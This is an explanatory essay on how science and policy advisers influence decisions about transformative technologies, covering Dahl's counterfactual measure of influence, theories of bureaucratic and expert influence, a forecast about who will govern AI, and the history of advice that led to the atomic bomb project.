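# How advisers influence decisions on transformative technologies

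## What advisers do and how their influence is judged

An adviser is a person or body that gives information or recommendations to a decision-maker, who has the authority to decide. The decision-maker may be a president, a minister, a military commander or a chief executive. Advisers are especially important for transformative technologies, such as nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence, whose development or use changes military, economic or social life on a large scale. A head of government who must choose whether to build, use or limit such a technology can rarely judge the technical case alone, and so depends on people who know more.

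An adviser's influence is the difference between what the decision-maker chose and what they would have chosen without the advice. By this measure, even well-known advice can have little influence. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on urban riots under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. Its report sold more than two million copies and embarrassed Johnson, but according to The Wilson Quarterly (2011) it brought no significant change in policy. Influence also doesn't show that advice was good, since bad advice can change a decision as easily as good advice.

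An adviser can also be a decision-maker. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, as "AI czar". Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Clayton is to lead a White House "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI. Someone in such a post may advise the president on some questions and decide others alone.

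### Five kinds of adviser

Advisers differ mainly in how they reach the decision-maker and in how much they depend on the people they advise.

A personal confidant has the decision-maker's trust, whatever their post. The standard American example is Harry Hopkins, Franklin Roosevelt's closest aide. Confidants seldom leave a record of who took which position first. The political scientist Robert Dahl remarked in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that such a record would clear up much of the mystery about Hopkins's role.

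An official science adviser holds a public post with defined responsibilities. In the United States, this is the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Some presidents have also made the director an assistant to the president, a role that allows confidential advice, according to the Congressional Research Service. Holding both posts is awkward because Congress can question the director about the office's work, but executive privilege lets the president keep an assistant's advice private.

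Standing committees bring in outside advisers on a continuing basis. US federal agencies had 1,019 of them in 2017, with 77,614 members (Feinstein and Hemel, *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, 2020). The highest-level committee is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists, engineers and executives. Trump appointed the first members of the present council on 25 March 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). Its task is to advise the president and recommend ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology (The White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026).

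An outside petitioner gives advice that nobody in office requested. The Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists have met since the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons, are one example. *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) observes that governments are often unwilling to listen to such groups without special lobbying. However, petitioners can raise a danger that officials have missed or would rather not discuss before an election.

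An embedded adviser works inside the organisation that receives the advice, like a weapons scientist in a defence ministry or a safety researcher in a technology company. Embedded advisers tend to know the most and have the most to lose. Gottstein and Matz point out that virtually all experts in nuclear weapons and space technology work for governments, so an independent second opinion is hard to find.

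People also move between these positions. The physicist John Holdren led energy studies for President Clinton's council and later became President Obama's science adviser.

### From advice to outcome

An expert's opinion affects the world through six steps: access, framing, information, recommendation, decision and execution. Advice can fail at any of them.

Access is the opportunity to put advice before the decision-maker while the choice is still open. Trump's first-term PCAST had almost none. Its members joined more than two years into the administration, and the president never met them. Scientists outside government also have trouble with access because they often do not know at which level officials prepare a decision, so a sound paper may go to the wrong official or arrive too late.

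Framing determines which question advisers answer. Governments frequently give their committees no authority to answer questions they weren't asked, and many committees are content with that. A panel asked how to build a weapon safely may therefore have no way to argue against building it. Advisers can sometimes frame the question themselves. At its first meeting with Obama, PCAST offered a list of possible studies, and he chose pandemics and vaccine development from it.

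Advisers then provide information about the facts, the likely consequences and how sure anyone is of them. Gottstein and Matz say that advisers often explain this unintelligibly, or pursue a single goal and ignore side effects, which often matter most politically. Experts also tend to leave out their assumptions and uncertainties, and a minister who suspects this has some reason to discount the rest of what they say.

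Opinions differ on how far advisers should go in recommending a course of action. Gottstein and Matz want experts to set out options with their risks, costs and benefits, but not to say what should be done unless the government has told them exactly what goal to pursue, because they regard choosing the goal as politics. John Marburger and Floyd Kvamme, who led PCAST under George W. Bush, took nearly the opposite approach, aiming for reports of 30 to 50 pages with recommendations that officials could act on at once. Both approaches can fail. Politicians can pick from a neutral list of options whichever benefit suits a plan they have already made, and they can easily reject a firm recommendation outright if it would lose them votes or if the opposition has already taken it up.

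Gottstein and Matz argue that most politicians, when making a decision, follow their own plans and take scientific advice only where it fits those plans. They support this view more with reasons than with figures.

Even when advisers win a favourable decision, it may never be carried out. Feinstein and Hemel studied four US committees that political appointees had used as a counterweight to career officials. Under Clinton, a committee on women in the armed services helped the Pentagon's political leaders carry out their agenda despite opposition from career staff. Under Obama, a committee on the detention of migrant families also had the backing of political appointees, but career staff in the immigration service blocked its attempts at reform.

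### The counterfactual test

Dahl gave the idea of influence an exact form. Let *w* be something the adviser does, such as warning a minister, and let *x* be the response, such as cancelling a project. The amount of influence, *M*, is a difference between two probabilities:

*M* = P(*x* given *w*) − P(*x* given no *w*)

In Dahl's example, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so the appeal's influence, *M*, is 0.3. *M* is zero if the two probabilities are equal, and negative if the appeal makes a tax rise less likely. To illustrate negative influence, Dahl imagined a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, but who would otherwise have stayed at home. An adviser whom the minister dislikes may have the same effect.

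An adviser's influence is hard to judge because we can't observe what would have been decided without the advice. Suppose a prime minister is considering whether to fund a reactor of an untried design. Her science adviser warns against it on Monday, and on Friday she decides not to fund it.

In one version of the story, the draft budget already included the money, and the energy and finance ministers had both urged her to go ahead. When she cut the project on Friday, she gave the adviser's reasons. Without the adviser, the country would almost certainly have built the reactor. The adviser raised the chance of cancellation from perhaps 0.1 to 0.8, so the adviser's influence is 0.7.

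In the other version, the finance ministry had refused the money two weeks earlier, and she had told colleagues that the project was dead. The adviser's warning gave her a respectable reason to give in parliament. The chance of cancellation was 0.95 with or without the warning, so the adviser did not influence the decision, even though the advice, the decision and the dates were the same as in the first version.

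The test is whether the advice changed the decision. A separate question is whether another person in the same post would have given the same advice. It distinguishes explanations based on individuals (agency) from those based on institutions and circumstances (structure).

### Why agreement proves little

The most common evidence for an adviser's influence is that the decision matched the advice. This evidence is weak, partly because leaders may appoint advisers who already agree with them. US law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view, but Feinstein and Hemel found that committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. They used campaign donations to estimate the politics of a random sample of 2,500 people who served on the committees between 1997 and 2017. Only 1,081 had donated enough to receive a score, so the finding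 strictly describes only those donors. Still, it is what one would expect if leaders choose advisers who share their views.

Leaders also use committees to justify decisions they have already made. For an agency head, this may help a policy survive in court. Appointing a panel can also give leaders more time and hide their unwillingness to act.

Advisers also adjust to the officials they advise. Allan Bromley, who chaired PCAST under George H.W. Bush, circulated its reports to Cabinet members for comment before publishing them. This is a sensible way to get officials to use a report, but it means that advisers and officials had reached some of their agreement before the advice became official. Dahl described the extreme case while trying to rank US senators by their influence on the Senate. Dahl had no records of who had lobbied whom, so the ranking relied on votes, and a senator who merely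 guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way would have ranked first. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Any adviser who is good at guessing what the boss wants presents the same problem.

Advisers can still be useful when they agree with the people they advise. The Pentagon's committee on women agreed with the political leadership but changed what happened by helping the leadership prevail over its own staff. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama (2011) draws on a database, case studies and more than 200 interviews to argue that high-level commissions are most valuable in a crisis, when politicians are under pressure to act and cannot agree on what to do. Without the commission's plan, the result may well be deadlock, so the plan can make a large difference even if many politicians liked it from the start.

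### Better evidence

In judging an adviser's influence, it is most useful to know what the decision-maker intended before receiving advice. Draft budgets, diaries and earlier instructions can show this. The order of events matters a great deal because it can show who proposed a policy first. Dahl imagined a company whose president secures instant obedience to every new policy. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had proposed each one beforehand.

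Judging an adviser's influence also requires knowing what rival advisers were urging. If they all wanted the same thing, it is hard to credit any one of them. In 2001 Christine Todd Whitman, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from fifty parts per billion to ten after an outside committee had confirmed the findings of the agency's own staff. The committee may have settled a real doubt, or the staff's findings may have been enough. We cannot tell which from the match between advice and decision. Influence is much easier to see when an adviser stood alone against the others and prevailed.

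Finally, advisers' influence can be judged by what happened to advice that departed from existing plans. When PCAST reviewed a proposed national nanotechnology programme for Clinton, an interagency group had already drafted it, so the council's endorsement is weak evidence of its influence. But the council also added a recommendation to spend some of the money on social and ethical questions. Whether the government followed that recommendation would be much better evidence than whether it adopted the programme.

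Political scientists call this way of assembling evidence process-tracing. *Studying expert influence* (Christensen, 2022) sets out the sequence to trace: what the experts and the other parties wanted at the outset, whether the experts got access, how they pressed their case, how the decision-makers responded, and how far the final decision reflected the experts' position. The method can rule out rival explanations, but it takes so much labour that researchers rarely manage more than a few cases. Surveys and statistical comparisons of documents cover many more cases but reveal less about each. Officials asked about expert influence may overstate it because relying on evidence sounds good, a policy paper may cite a report in order to reject it, and spoken advice may leave no text. *The effectiveness of measuring influence*, a review by the research service GSDRC, reports that a large body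 of research finds the available tools neither rigorous nor replicable.

Dahl anticipated the complaint that the right data hardly ever exist. He replied that an exact definition still shows how each makeshift measure is defective.

### Instrumental and symbolic advice

A government may want instrumental or symbolic advice from experts. Instrumental advice helps decision-makers understand a problem or choose a policy. Symbolic advice lends the experts' prestige to a decision, often one already made, or shows the public that the government takes a subject seriously.

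Evans and Matthews (2024), in *Public advocates, private advisors*, applied this distinction to PCAST from 1990 to 2023, using archives and 19 oral histories with former members. They looked at the council's independence, the conditions in which it deliberated, the type of advice it gave and the publicity around it. They treated private debate and substantive proposals as signs of an instrumental role, and visible dependence on the White House and a carefully managed public image as signs of a symbolic one.

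They found both roles under every president, in proportions that varied with funding, presidential attention and the priorities of the council's leaders. George H.W. Bush held his council's first meeting at Camp David. Clinton's council had so little money that one member, David Shaw, paid for a report himself. Obama often attended his council's meetings, and it produced 36 reports and letters containing 440 recommendations, while Trump's first council produced three reports.

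Evans and Matthews count well-developed recommendations as a sign of an "instrumental" role even when nobody acts on them, so "instrumental" does not mean "influential". Conversely, Christensen points out that a government may end up following a commission it appointed for show. The interviews are also limited as evidence of influence, since former members have some motive to believe that their work mattered. Evans and Matthews write that the field still needs a measure of expert influence.

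Their examples of success vary in strength. They write that a 2015 PCAST report on hearing technology led to a rule change that let Americans buy hearing aids over the counter. This case is fairly persuasive because the change is specific and the subject is outside the council's usual range. They also credit the council's 2009 report on the H1N1 influenza pandemic with the creation of a White House directorate for global health security in 2015. But the directorate came six years later, and the West African Ebola epidemic began in between, so the president might well have created it without the report.

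## Explanations from individuals and explanations from institutions

Some theories in political science attribute an adviser's influence to the individual, and others to the post, the institution around it or the circumstances of the time. Most of their evidence comes from foreign and defence policy, and much of it concerns presidents and ministries, so some of the theories must be extended to cover science advisers.

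### Leaders who made a difference

Byman and Pollack (2001) argue in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* that differences between people can explain why some states fight and others don't. They open with an episode that shows how much one person can matter. In January 1762 Prussia was close to defeat by France, Austria and Russia when the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter, idolised the Prussian king and made peace at once, and Prussia survived. Byman and Pollack were arguing against a school of thought, led by the theorist Kenneth Waltz, that explains wars by the distribution of power among states. Waltz had argued that human nature can't cause war, because it is constant while war comes and goes. Byman and Pollack answer that people vary enormously in ambition and appetite for risk.

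In their account, leaders set a state's aims, choose its strategy and affect how other states respond to it. Leaders matter most when power is concentrated in one person, when the pressures on a government conflict or are ambiguous, and when circumstances are changing fast. The theory would be weakened if leaders with very different temperaments repeatedly made the same choices under these conditions.

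Their example of conflicting pressures is the Falklands War of 1982. The Foreign Office urged Margaret Thatcher not to send a task force, defence officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, the Treasury feared the cost, and Washington wanted a diplomatic solution. Thatcher's decision to go to war is decent evidence that the prime minister mattered, but also evidence that most of her advisers did not. There was at least one exception, Admiral Henry Leach, the head of the navy, who told her that a task force could retake the islands.

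A theory about leaders doesn't necessarily apply to the people around them. Byman and Pollack list generals, diplomats and other people below the top as a subject for later research. Their theory does imply that an adviser's influence depends heavily on who the leader is. Napoleon, for example, too often ignored his foreign minister Talleyrand's advice to settle disputes by negotiation. Advisers had to flatter Saddam Hussein to survive, and he seldom received useful advice.

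Napoleon, Hitler and Bismarck are not a fair sample of leaders. Byman and Pollack admit that they chose exceptional people, and reply that such people account for a great deal of history. That is a good reason to study them, but cases chosen for a remarkable individual cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary minister makes a difference, let alone an ordinary adviser.

### Proposals waiting for their moment

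John Kingdon's theory is about people who promote proposals, whether or not they hold office. He developed it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) from interviews in Washington about health and transport policy. Kingdon observed that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Officials notice a problem because of an accident or a bad statistic. Specialists spend years refining proposals, often without a particular problem in mind. Elections and changes in public mood happen independently of both.

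Occasionally the three come together, and a policy window opens for a short time. Someone still has to connect them, and a policy entrepreneur, a person who has invested time and reputation in a proposal, can do so by presenting it as the answer to the problem everyone is worried about. Much of the work happens beforehand, while nobody in power is interested. The entrepreneur drafts the plan, gets specialists used to it and finds allies.

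If Kingdon is right, advocates with a prepared proposal should fail until a policy window opens, and an open window should lead to less policy change when nobody has a proposal ready. It would count against him if governments adopted much the same policies during open windows whether or not anyone had been pushing for them.

It is too easy to identify a window after the fact, by assuming that it must have been open because the proposal succeeded. A researcher can avoid this by defining windows through events that anyone could have seen at the time, such as a change of government, and by counting the proposals that failed as well. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista followed this approach in his work on Soviet security policy. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) describes a comparison of issues with and without outside advocates, and with and without windows, that includes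 cases in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate.

Even a careful study of this kind does not settle whether a particular entrepreneur was replaceable. In a field with many advocates, losing one may change little except who gets the credit. In Kingdon's theory, an individual matters most when few people understand the subject and only one of them has a plan.

### Where officials sit

The best-known explanation from institutions comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, whose *Essence of Decision* (1971) examined the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Allison objected to treating a government as one person weighing options. In what he called bureaucratic politics, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and unequal power. An official who runs an organisation has to protect its budget and keep the loyalty of its staff, and deals every day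 with its part of the problem. The usual phrase, "where you stand depends on where you sit", means that the job shapes the official's opinions in this way.

Allison's example was a dispute over the B-36 bomber, in which two officials' positions were predictable from their jobs. An admiral told Congress that the plane was a bad gamble, while the civilian head of the Air Force praised its ability to destroy distant targets.

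Regular procedures, which Allison called action-channels, also determine who takes part in a decision and at what stage. An adviser outside the channel may have no chance to present even an excellent argument.

Allison gave a related explanation based on organisational routine instead of bargaining. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a limited air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force based its detailed plan on an existing one for a massive attack, which also covered airports and storage depots. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to require extensive bombing. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, partly because the limited strike looked impossible and partly because of moral objections to a surprise attack. The limited strike became an option again only in the second week, when a closer look showed that moving the missiles would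 take six days. Nobody had needed to argue that the limited strike was impossible, and anyone drafting the plan from the same manual would probably have made the same mistake.

Allison's bargaining theory predicts that a new person in the same job should hold the same opinions. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, tested this prediction against Allison's own case, the missile crisis, and found that it often failed. The military did urge force, but the secretary of defence took a much more peaceful line. Elder statesmen such as Dean Acheson had no department to defend, and Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to any agency. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defence argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military.

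Allison had already allowed that officials also bring personal "baggage" to their posts. But this makes the theory much less testable, because it can explain an official who follows the department's line by the post and one who doesn't by the baggage.

Krasner's more serious objection was that the bargainers aren't equals. The president appoints the heads of departments, usually people who share his values, and can dismiss them. He also chooses whom to listen to. Robert Kennedy's post as attorney general gave him no claim to a role in the missile crisis, but he was at the centre of it because his brother wanted him there. On 27 October the president also vetoed his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft missile site after an American spy plane was shot down. Krasner argued that agencies make policy by themselves only when the president isn't paying attention, and that the president's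 values determine what he pays attention to. He thought the opposite view was dangerous as well as mistaken, because voters can hardly punish a leader for decisions they attribute to the bureaucracy.

*Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation* (Malis and Thrall 2025) offers a way to reconcile Allison with Krasner. In its theory, officials' influence depends on how hard it is for political leaders to supervise them. When domestic politics takes up more of a leader's time, officials have more freedom, and their preferences and abilities have more effect on foreign policy. The same diplomat should therefore have more influence under a distracted president than under an attentive one. This prediction is better than Allison's because a researcher can observe the demands on a leader's time without first knowing who won the argument.

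Allison's original models have not held up well. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examines their internal logic and concludes that all three, including the rational-choice model he criticised, need substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein, reviewing the 1999 edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that it still neither explained the missile crisis nor resolved some of the old conceptual problems. Allison's maxim is more plausible as a claim about knowledge, that people in different posts know and pass on different things, than as a claim about loyalty. *Informing the Leader* (Schub, 2022) tests a theory of this sort.

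### Hard to enter, powerful once inside

Allison's theory concerns posts within one government. Thomas Risse-Kappen asked why the same advice has so much more influence in some countries than in others. He studied "common security", the idea that a country cannot make itself safe by making its rival feel threatened. West European peace researchers and social democrats developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s and promoted it in both East and West.

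Risse-Kappen argued that outsiders need both a way into the political system and allies inside it who are strong enough to get a policy adopted. The structure of the state determines which of these is harder to obtain.

In the Soviet Union, experts had very few ways to reach policymakers. Under Leonid Brezhnev, contacts between Western experts and Soviet research institutes had almost no effect on policy. Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to listen, and under him the idea of common security reached the leadership quickly. An international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme had published the idea in 1982, and Gorbachev was using very similar language by February 1986. In the United States, experts easily got a hearing in Congress but could not build a lasting coalition, and common security remained a minority view. In West Germany, the idea spread slowly through parties, churches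 and trade unions. After about ten years, even the conservative government had adopted much of the language.

A centralised state is harder to enter but gives more influence to those who get in. Evangelista finds that when the Soviet system opened up after 1989, advocates of disarmament became freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting them carried out. Comparing the same country under different institutions is about as close to an experiment as this literature comes, but it is still not very close, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and much else changed at the same time. The general claim would be wrong if, across many cases, advisers with access to a leader had no more influence in centralised states than in open ones.

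Risse-Kappen argued that economic decline left Gorbachev several courses, so it can't explain why he chose to retreat. Gorbachev had no firm convictions about foreign policy when he came to power, and he followed his speeches with large troop cuts. These points are a reasonable reply to sceptics who might say that decline forced the retreat and that he borrowed Western phrases to justify it. But Risse-Kappen also conceded that the ideas both persuaded Soviet leaders and helped them justify the change, and that he could not separate the two effects.

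The theory also depends on an individual more than its emphasis on institutions suggests. The Soviet state was just as centralised under Brezhnev, but the advice had no effect. In their point about concentrated power, Byman and Pollack describe the same mechanism from the leader's side: a centralised state magnifies the leader's preferences and, with them, the influence of the advisers the leader trusts.

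### Experts who agree with one another

Peter Haas attributed influence to networks of experts, which he called epistemic communities. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue on the subject, Haas (1992) argued that leaders facing a complex technical problem often don't know what their country's interests are. They turn to specialists, whose description of the problem affects what the leaders think they want. The experts may also propose policies and identify points on which governments could agree. Their influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help create.

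Haas's explanation lies between the individual and the institution because it attributes influence to a network of experts. Any one member is replaceable, since colleagues would say much the same thing, but the network as a whole is not. The theory implies that experts should have most influence when leaders are uncertain and the experts agree. If experts who agreed had no more influence than experts who were divided, with leaders equally uncertain in both cases, Haas would be wrong about the mechanism.

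Risse-Kappen's comparison is the most damaging objection. The same ideas succeeded in Moscow and failed in Washington, so agreement among the experts can't have been enough. Haas could fairly answer that he never claimed it was, and that he accepted that the results depend on how far states put their power behind the experts' practices. But politics then explains much of the outcome. Krasner's argument also applies, since a leader who dislikes one group of experts can often find another.

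In *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*, Drezner studied agencies that governments set up to advance a particular idea. He argued that an agency insulated from the rest of the bureaucracy is more likely to survive but unlikely to affect the broad direction of policy. Experts may therefore gain a lasting institution but have little influence on policy outside it.

Research on epistemic communities has been slow to settle these points. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept had developed little since the 1992 special issue, and that most studies looked only at groups of scientists. Lawyers, soldiers and diplomats can also form epistemic communities. If researchers study only scientists, they can't tell whether a group's influence comes from its scientific knowledge or simply from agreement among its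 members as professionals.

### What would change if the adviser changed

A recent review, *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost, 2025), offers a way to organise these arguments. It covers both foreign policy advisers and the staff of international organisations, and sorts the ways they gain influence by how centralised decision-making is and by what criteria political leaders use to select officials.

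Selection is the more useful addition for judging advisers. A leader who picks staff for loyalty will mostly hear agreement, while one who picks for expertise is more likely to hear unwelcome advice, which has more potential to change the decision. Centralisation affects how many other people have to be persuaded. The scheme's weakness is that it classifies influence without measuring it, but it does suggest a direction for research. A researcher could follow a government that changed its rules for appointing advisers while keeping the same decision structure. Tyler Jost, who co-wrote the review, has pursued the institutional side in a book on why governments miscalculate in crises. Mastro (2025) discusses the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*.

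The table below shows what each theory implies for three changes. Some entries extend the theories, because most of the theories were meant to address only one of these changes.

| Theory | Another person becomes the adviser | The institution changes | The advice goes against the leader's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual leaders | Little changes unless the leader changes too | Stronger checks reduce the leader's effect, and a favoured adviser's with it | A strong leader overrides the advice |
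| Policy entrepreneurs | The proposal may miss its window | Windows open at other times and for other people | The proposal waits for a new leader or a new public mood |
| Bureaucratic politics | The same post produces the same opinions | Opinions and bargaining power shift with the posts | The leader has to bargain and may not get everything |
| Centralised and open states | Little changes if the successor has the same access | More openings mean easier access and less effect | The advice fails in a centralised state; in an open one it may find other allies |
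| Epistemic communities | Little changes, because colleagues share the same views | The experts lose influence if they lose their institutional base | The experts may change what the leader sees as an interest, if the leader is uncertain |
| Centralisation and selection | The effect depends on what the leader selects for | Influence moves to different officials | The leader selects other advisers |

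Kingdon's theory is the only one in which replacing a single adviser regularly makes a large difference, and even then the effect depends on how many other people could have done the job. The theories agree much more about cases where interests are opposed. Most imply that advice fails when a powerful leader has a settled reason to reject it. This is close to the claim that only decision-makers have reliable influence, which can be tested against the history of the atomic bomb. Haas's theory provides the main exception, but it applies only when a leader is unsure what the country's interests are.

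### A forecast about AI researchers

Most of these theories explain past events, but Jade Leung, then a doctoral student at Oxford, used a structural theory to make predictions. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) covers technologies that have many uses, great economic value and a substantial effect on national security. The actors in her model are the state, firms and researchers, each with its own goals, resources and constraints. Their relations change as the technology moves from early promise through commercial spread to a stage of consolidation and conflict.

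At first the state, firms and researchers have good reasons to cooperate. The state needs what firms can build, and both fund research. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge and equipment to foreign adversaries. Leung found that American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography fitted much of this pattern.

Leung predicted that the state would press AI firms harder to serve national defence, that its control would probably grow through tools such as export restrictions, and that researchers' political influence would shrink. The last prediction was bold in 2019, because many people had taken events at Google the year before as a sign that researchers were gaining power. Employees there had protested against a Pentagon contract, and the company had decided not to renew it and had promised not to build AI for weapons. Leung's theory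 implied that researchers' gain in power would not last, whoever they were.

Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly support her. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its published principles. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. President Trump took fourteen months to appoint the first members of his science council, and in October 2026 he chose the head of US intelligence to coordinate AI policy. The record on export restrictions is mixed. In May 2025 the administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world. A state that loosens its controls may still be able to tighten them, but the withdrawal doesn't fit the steady growth that the prediction suggests.

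The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a researcher. Scientists run several leading AI companies and meet with heads of government. Leung's model treats firms and researchers as separate actors, so a scientist who runs a company would seem to belong with the firms. If so, researchers have lost influence, while some former researchers have gained a great deal of it by becoming executives. Google's reversal is the clearest evidence for her prediction, because it undid the concession that had seemed to prove the opposite. But it concerns only one company's policy, and employees elsewhere may have prevented decisions that never became public.

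## The atomic bomb: scientists who started the project and could not steer it

Between 1939 and 1942, physicists and science administrators persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to pursue an atomic bomb. In 1944 and 1945, many of the same people tried to influence how the United States would use the bomb and whether it would share control of it, and they got almost nothing they asked for. By then they had more prestige than before and about as much access to leaders, so neither explains the difference in results.

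### The letter and the Uranium Committee

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled Berlin in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction later that year. If a neutron striking an atom released more than one neutron, the reaction would grow by itself and could release enormous energy. He knew of no material that could do this until December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. In March 1939 Szilard helped show that fission releases neutrons. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

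Szilard's circle first approached the government with little success. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi explained the possibilities to a Navy committee, after which a Navy adviser telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July the same adviser told Szilard that the Navy had almost no way to fund such research. Szilard then went to Albert Einstein, at first for help in warning Belgium not to sell Congolese uranium to Germany. A fellow refugee referred Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt. Sachs told him to bypass the government departments and offered to deliver a letter from Einstein to the president personally.

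Einstein's letter was dated 2 August 1939, but Sachs did not see Roosevelt until October. An official history by the US Department of Energy attributes the delay to the president's preoccupation with Europe. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt heard Sachs out and then told an aide, "This requires action!" He approved research because he thought the country could not risk letting Hitler be the only leader with such bombs. The advice gave him a way to pursue an aim he already had.

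Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one Army officer and one Navy officer. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's public account of the project, it was the only official body on uranium until June 1940. At its first meeting, on 21 October 1939, the Army's representative said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist, replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. The officer told the scientists they could have their money.

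The committee promised $6,000, which arrived in the spring of 1940. Szilard wrote that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and that spring. He got another meeting only after proposing to publish his reactor calculations unless the government acted. Briggs later appointed the most active scientists to a technical subcommittee, then announced at its first meeting that he would dissolve it. He feared a congressional investigation if the government spent half a million dollars on their recommendation and no chain reaction followed.

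### Vannevar Bush and the British report

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, proposed to Roosevelt that civilian scientists develop weapons under a body that reported directly to the president. *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, a Palladium article by Zachary Lerangis, describes how Bush first gathered support in the military, Congress and the administration. His most important ally was Harry Hopkins, who prepared Roosevelt for the meeting. Bush recalled that he got approval in less than ten minutes. According to the Nuclear Museum, his National Defense Research Committee took over and reorganised the Uranium Committee in June 1940.

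For about a year this did little to advance the bomb. Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, insisted that advice come through official channels. When a British scientist urged Conant to speed up fission research, Conant ended the conversation because the complaint was "out of channels". Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, made the same case, and Bush told him that he could work through the organisation's procedures or stay outside it. Bush had some reason to be strict, because he was sorting through many inventions that their promoters all called vital to the war. But the rule was somewhat hypocritical, since Bush admitted that he had created his own organisation by going around established channels.

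The information that changed his mind came from Britain. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists there, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. An earlier published estimate was tens of tons. Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. In two years, the American programme had not considered the fast-neutron method the British proposed.

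Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, compared the committee's estimates with what happened. The committee expected a bomb to need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, about a sixth of what the Hiroshima bomb contained, and underestimated the explosion by a factor of about four. It was much further off on cost, estimating $20 million for a plant able to make ten bombs a year, when the American uranium plants cost more than forty times that.

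Briggs filed the British findings away without showing them to his scientists. A gatekeeper like Briggs, who controls which people and papers reach the decision-maker, can block advice without arguing against it. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Lawrence about the results, and both men lobbied for a larger effort. Bush had disregarded an unofficial copy of the report, but when the official version arrived, he took the matter to Roosevelt.

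Bush and Roosevelt met on 9 October 1941, with Vice President Henry Wallace present. Lerangis credits this meeting with releasing the money for a massive acceleration. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes a narrower approval, under which Bush could find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost but needed further permission before starting production. On 27 November Bush sent Roosevelt an American committee's report confirming the main British conclusions. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten days later. Smyth records that by 18 December Conant was describing an "all-out effort" to the project's leaders. Roosevelt's written reply reached Bush in January 1942 and consisted of an OK and a suggestion that Bush keep the report in his safe.

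### Was the letter necessary?

The Nuclear Museum calls the Einstein–Szilard letter "vital" because Roosevelt quickly created the Uranium Committee and a bomb project eventually followed. That sequence doesn't show that the letter led to the bomb, and the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that it did. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), he points out that Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter, and that by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. He thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if matters had stayed there. The push to build one came from the British programme, which developed independently of Einstein's letter.

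Ord's comparison of countries strengthens Wellerstein's case, although Ord credits Szilard with the largest role in involving the American government. All five major powers he studied started some kind of atomic programme. In Germany, officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, months before Sachs saw Roosevelt. Britain had a serious programme by 1940 and Japan by 1941. Once physicists everywhere knew about fission, somebody was likely to warn each government. Scaling up was much rarer. The American programme spent about $15 million up to September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three years, and no other country came close during the war.

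The letter did help by securing money for the graphite that Fermi used to make measurements needed for a reactor, and reactors later produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. It may also have done some harm, because it put the subject under an official committee led by a man who was in no hurry. Without the committee, the British report, which he left unread, would have gone to somebody else who might have read it.

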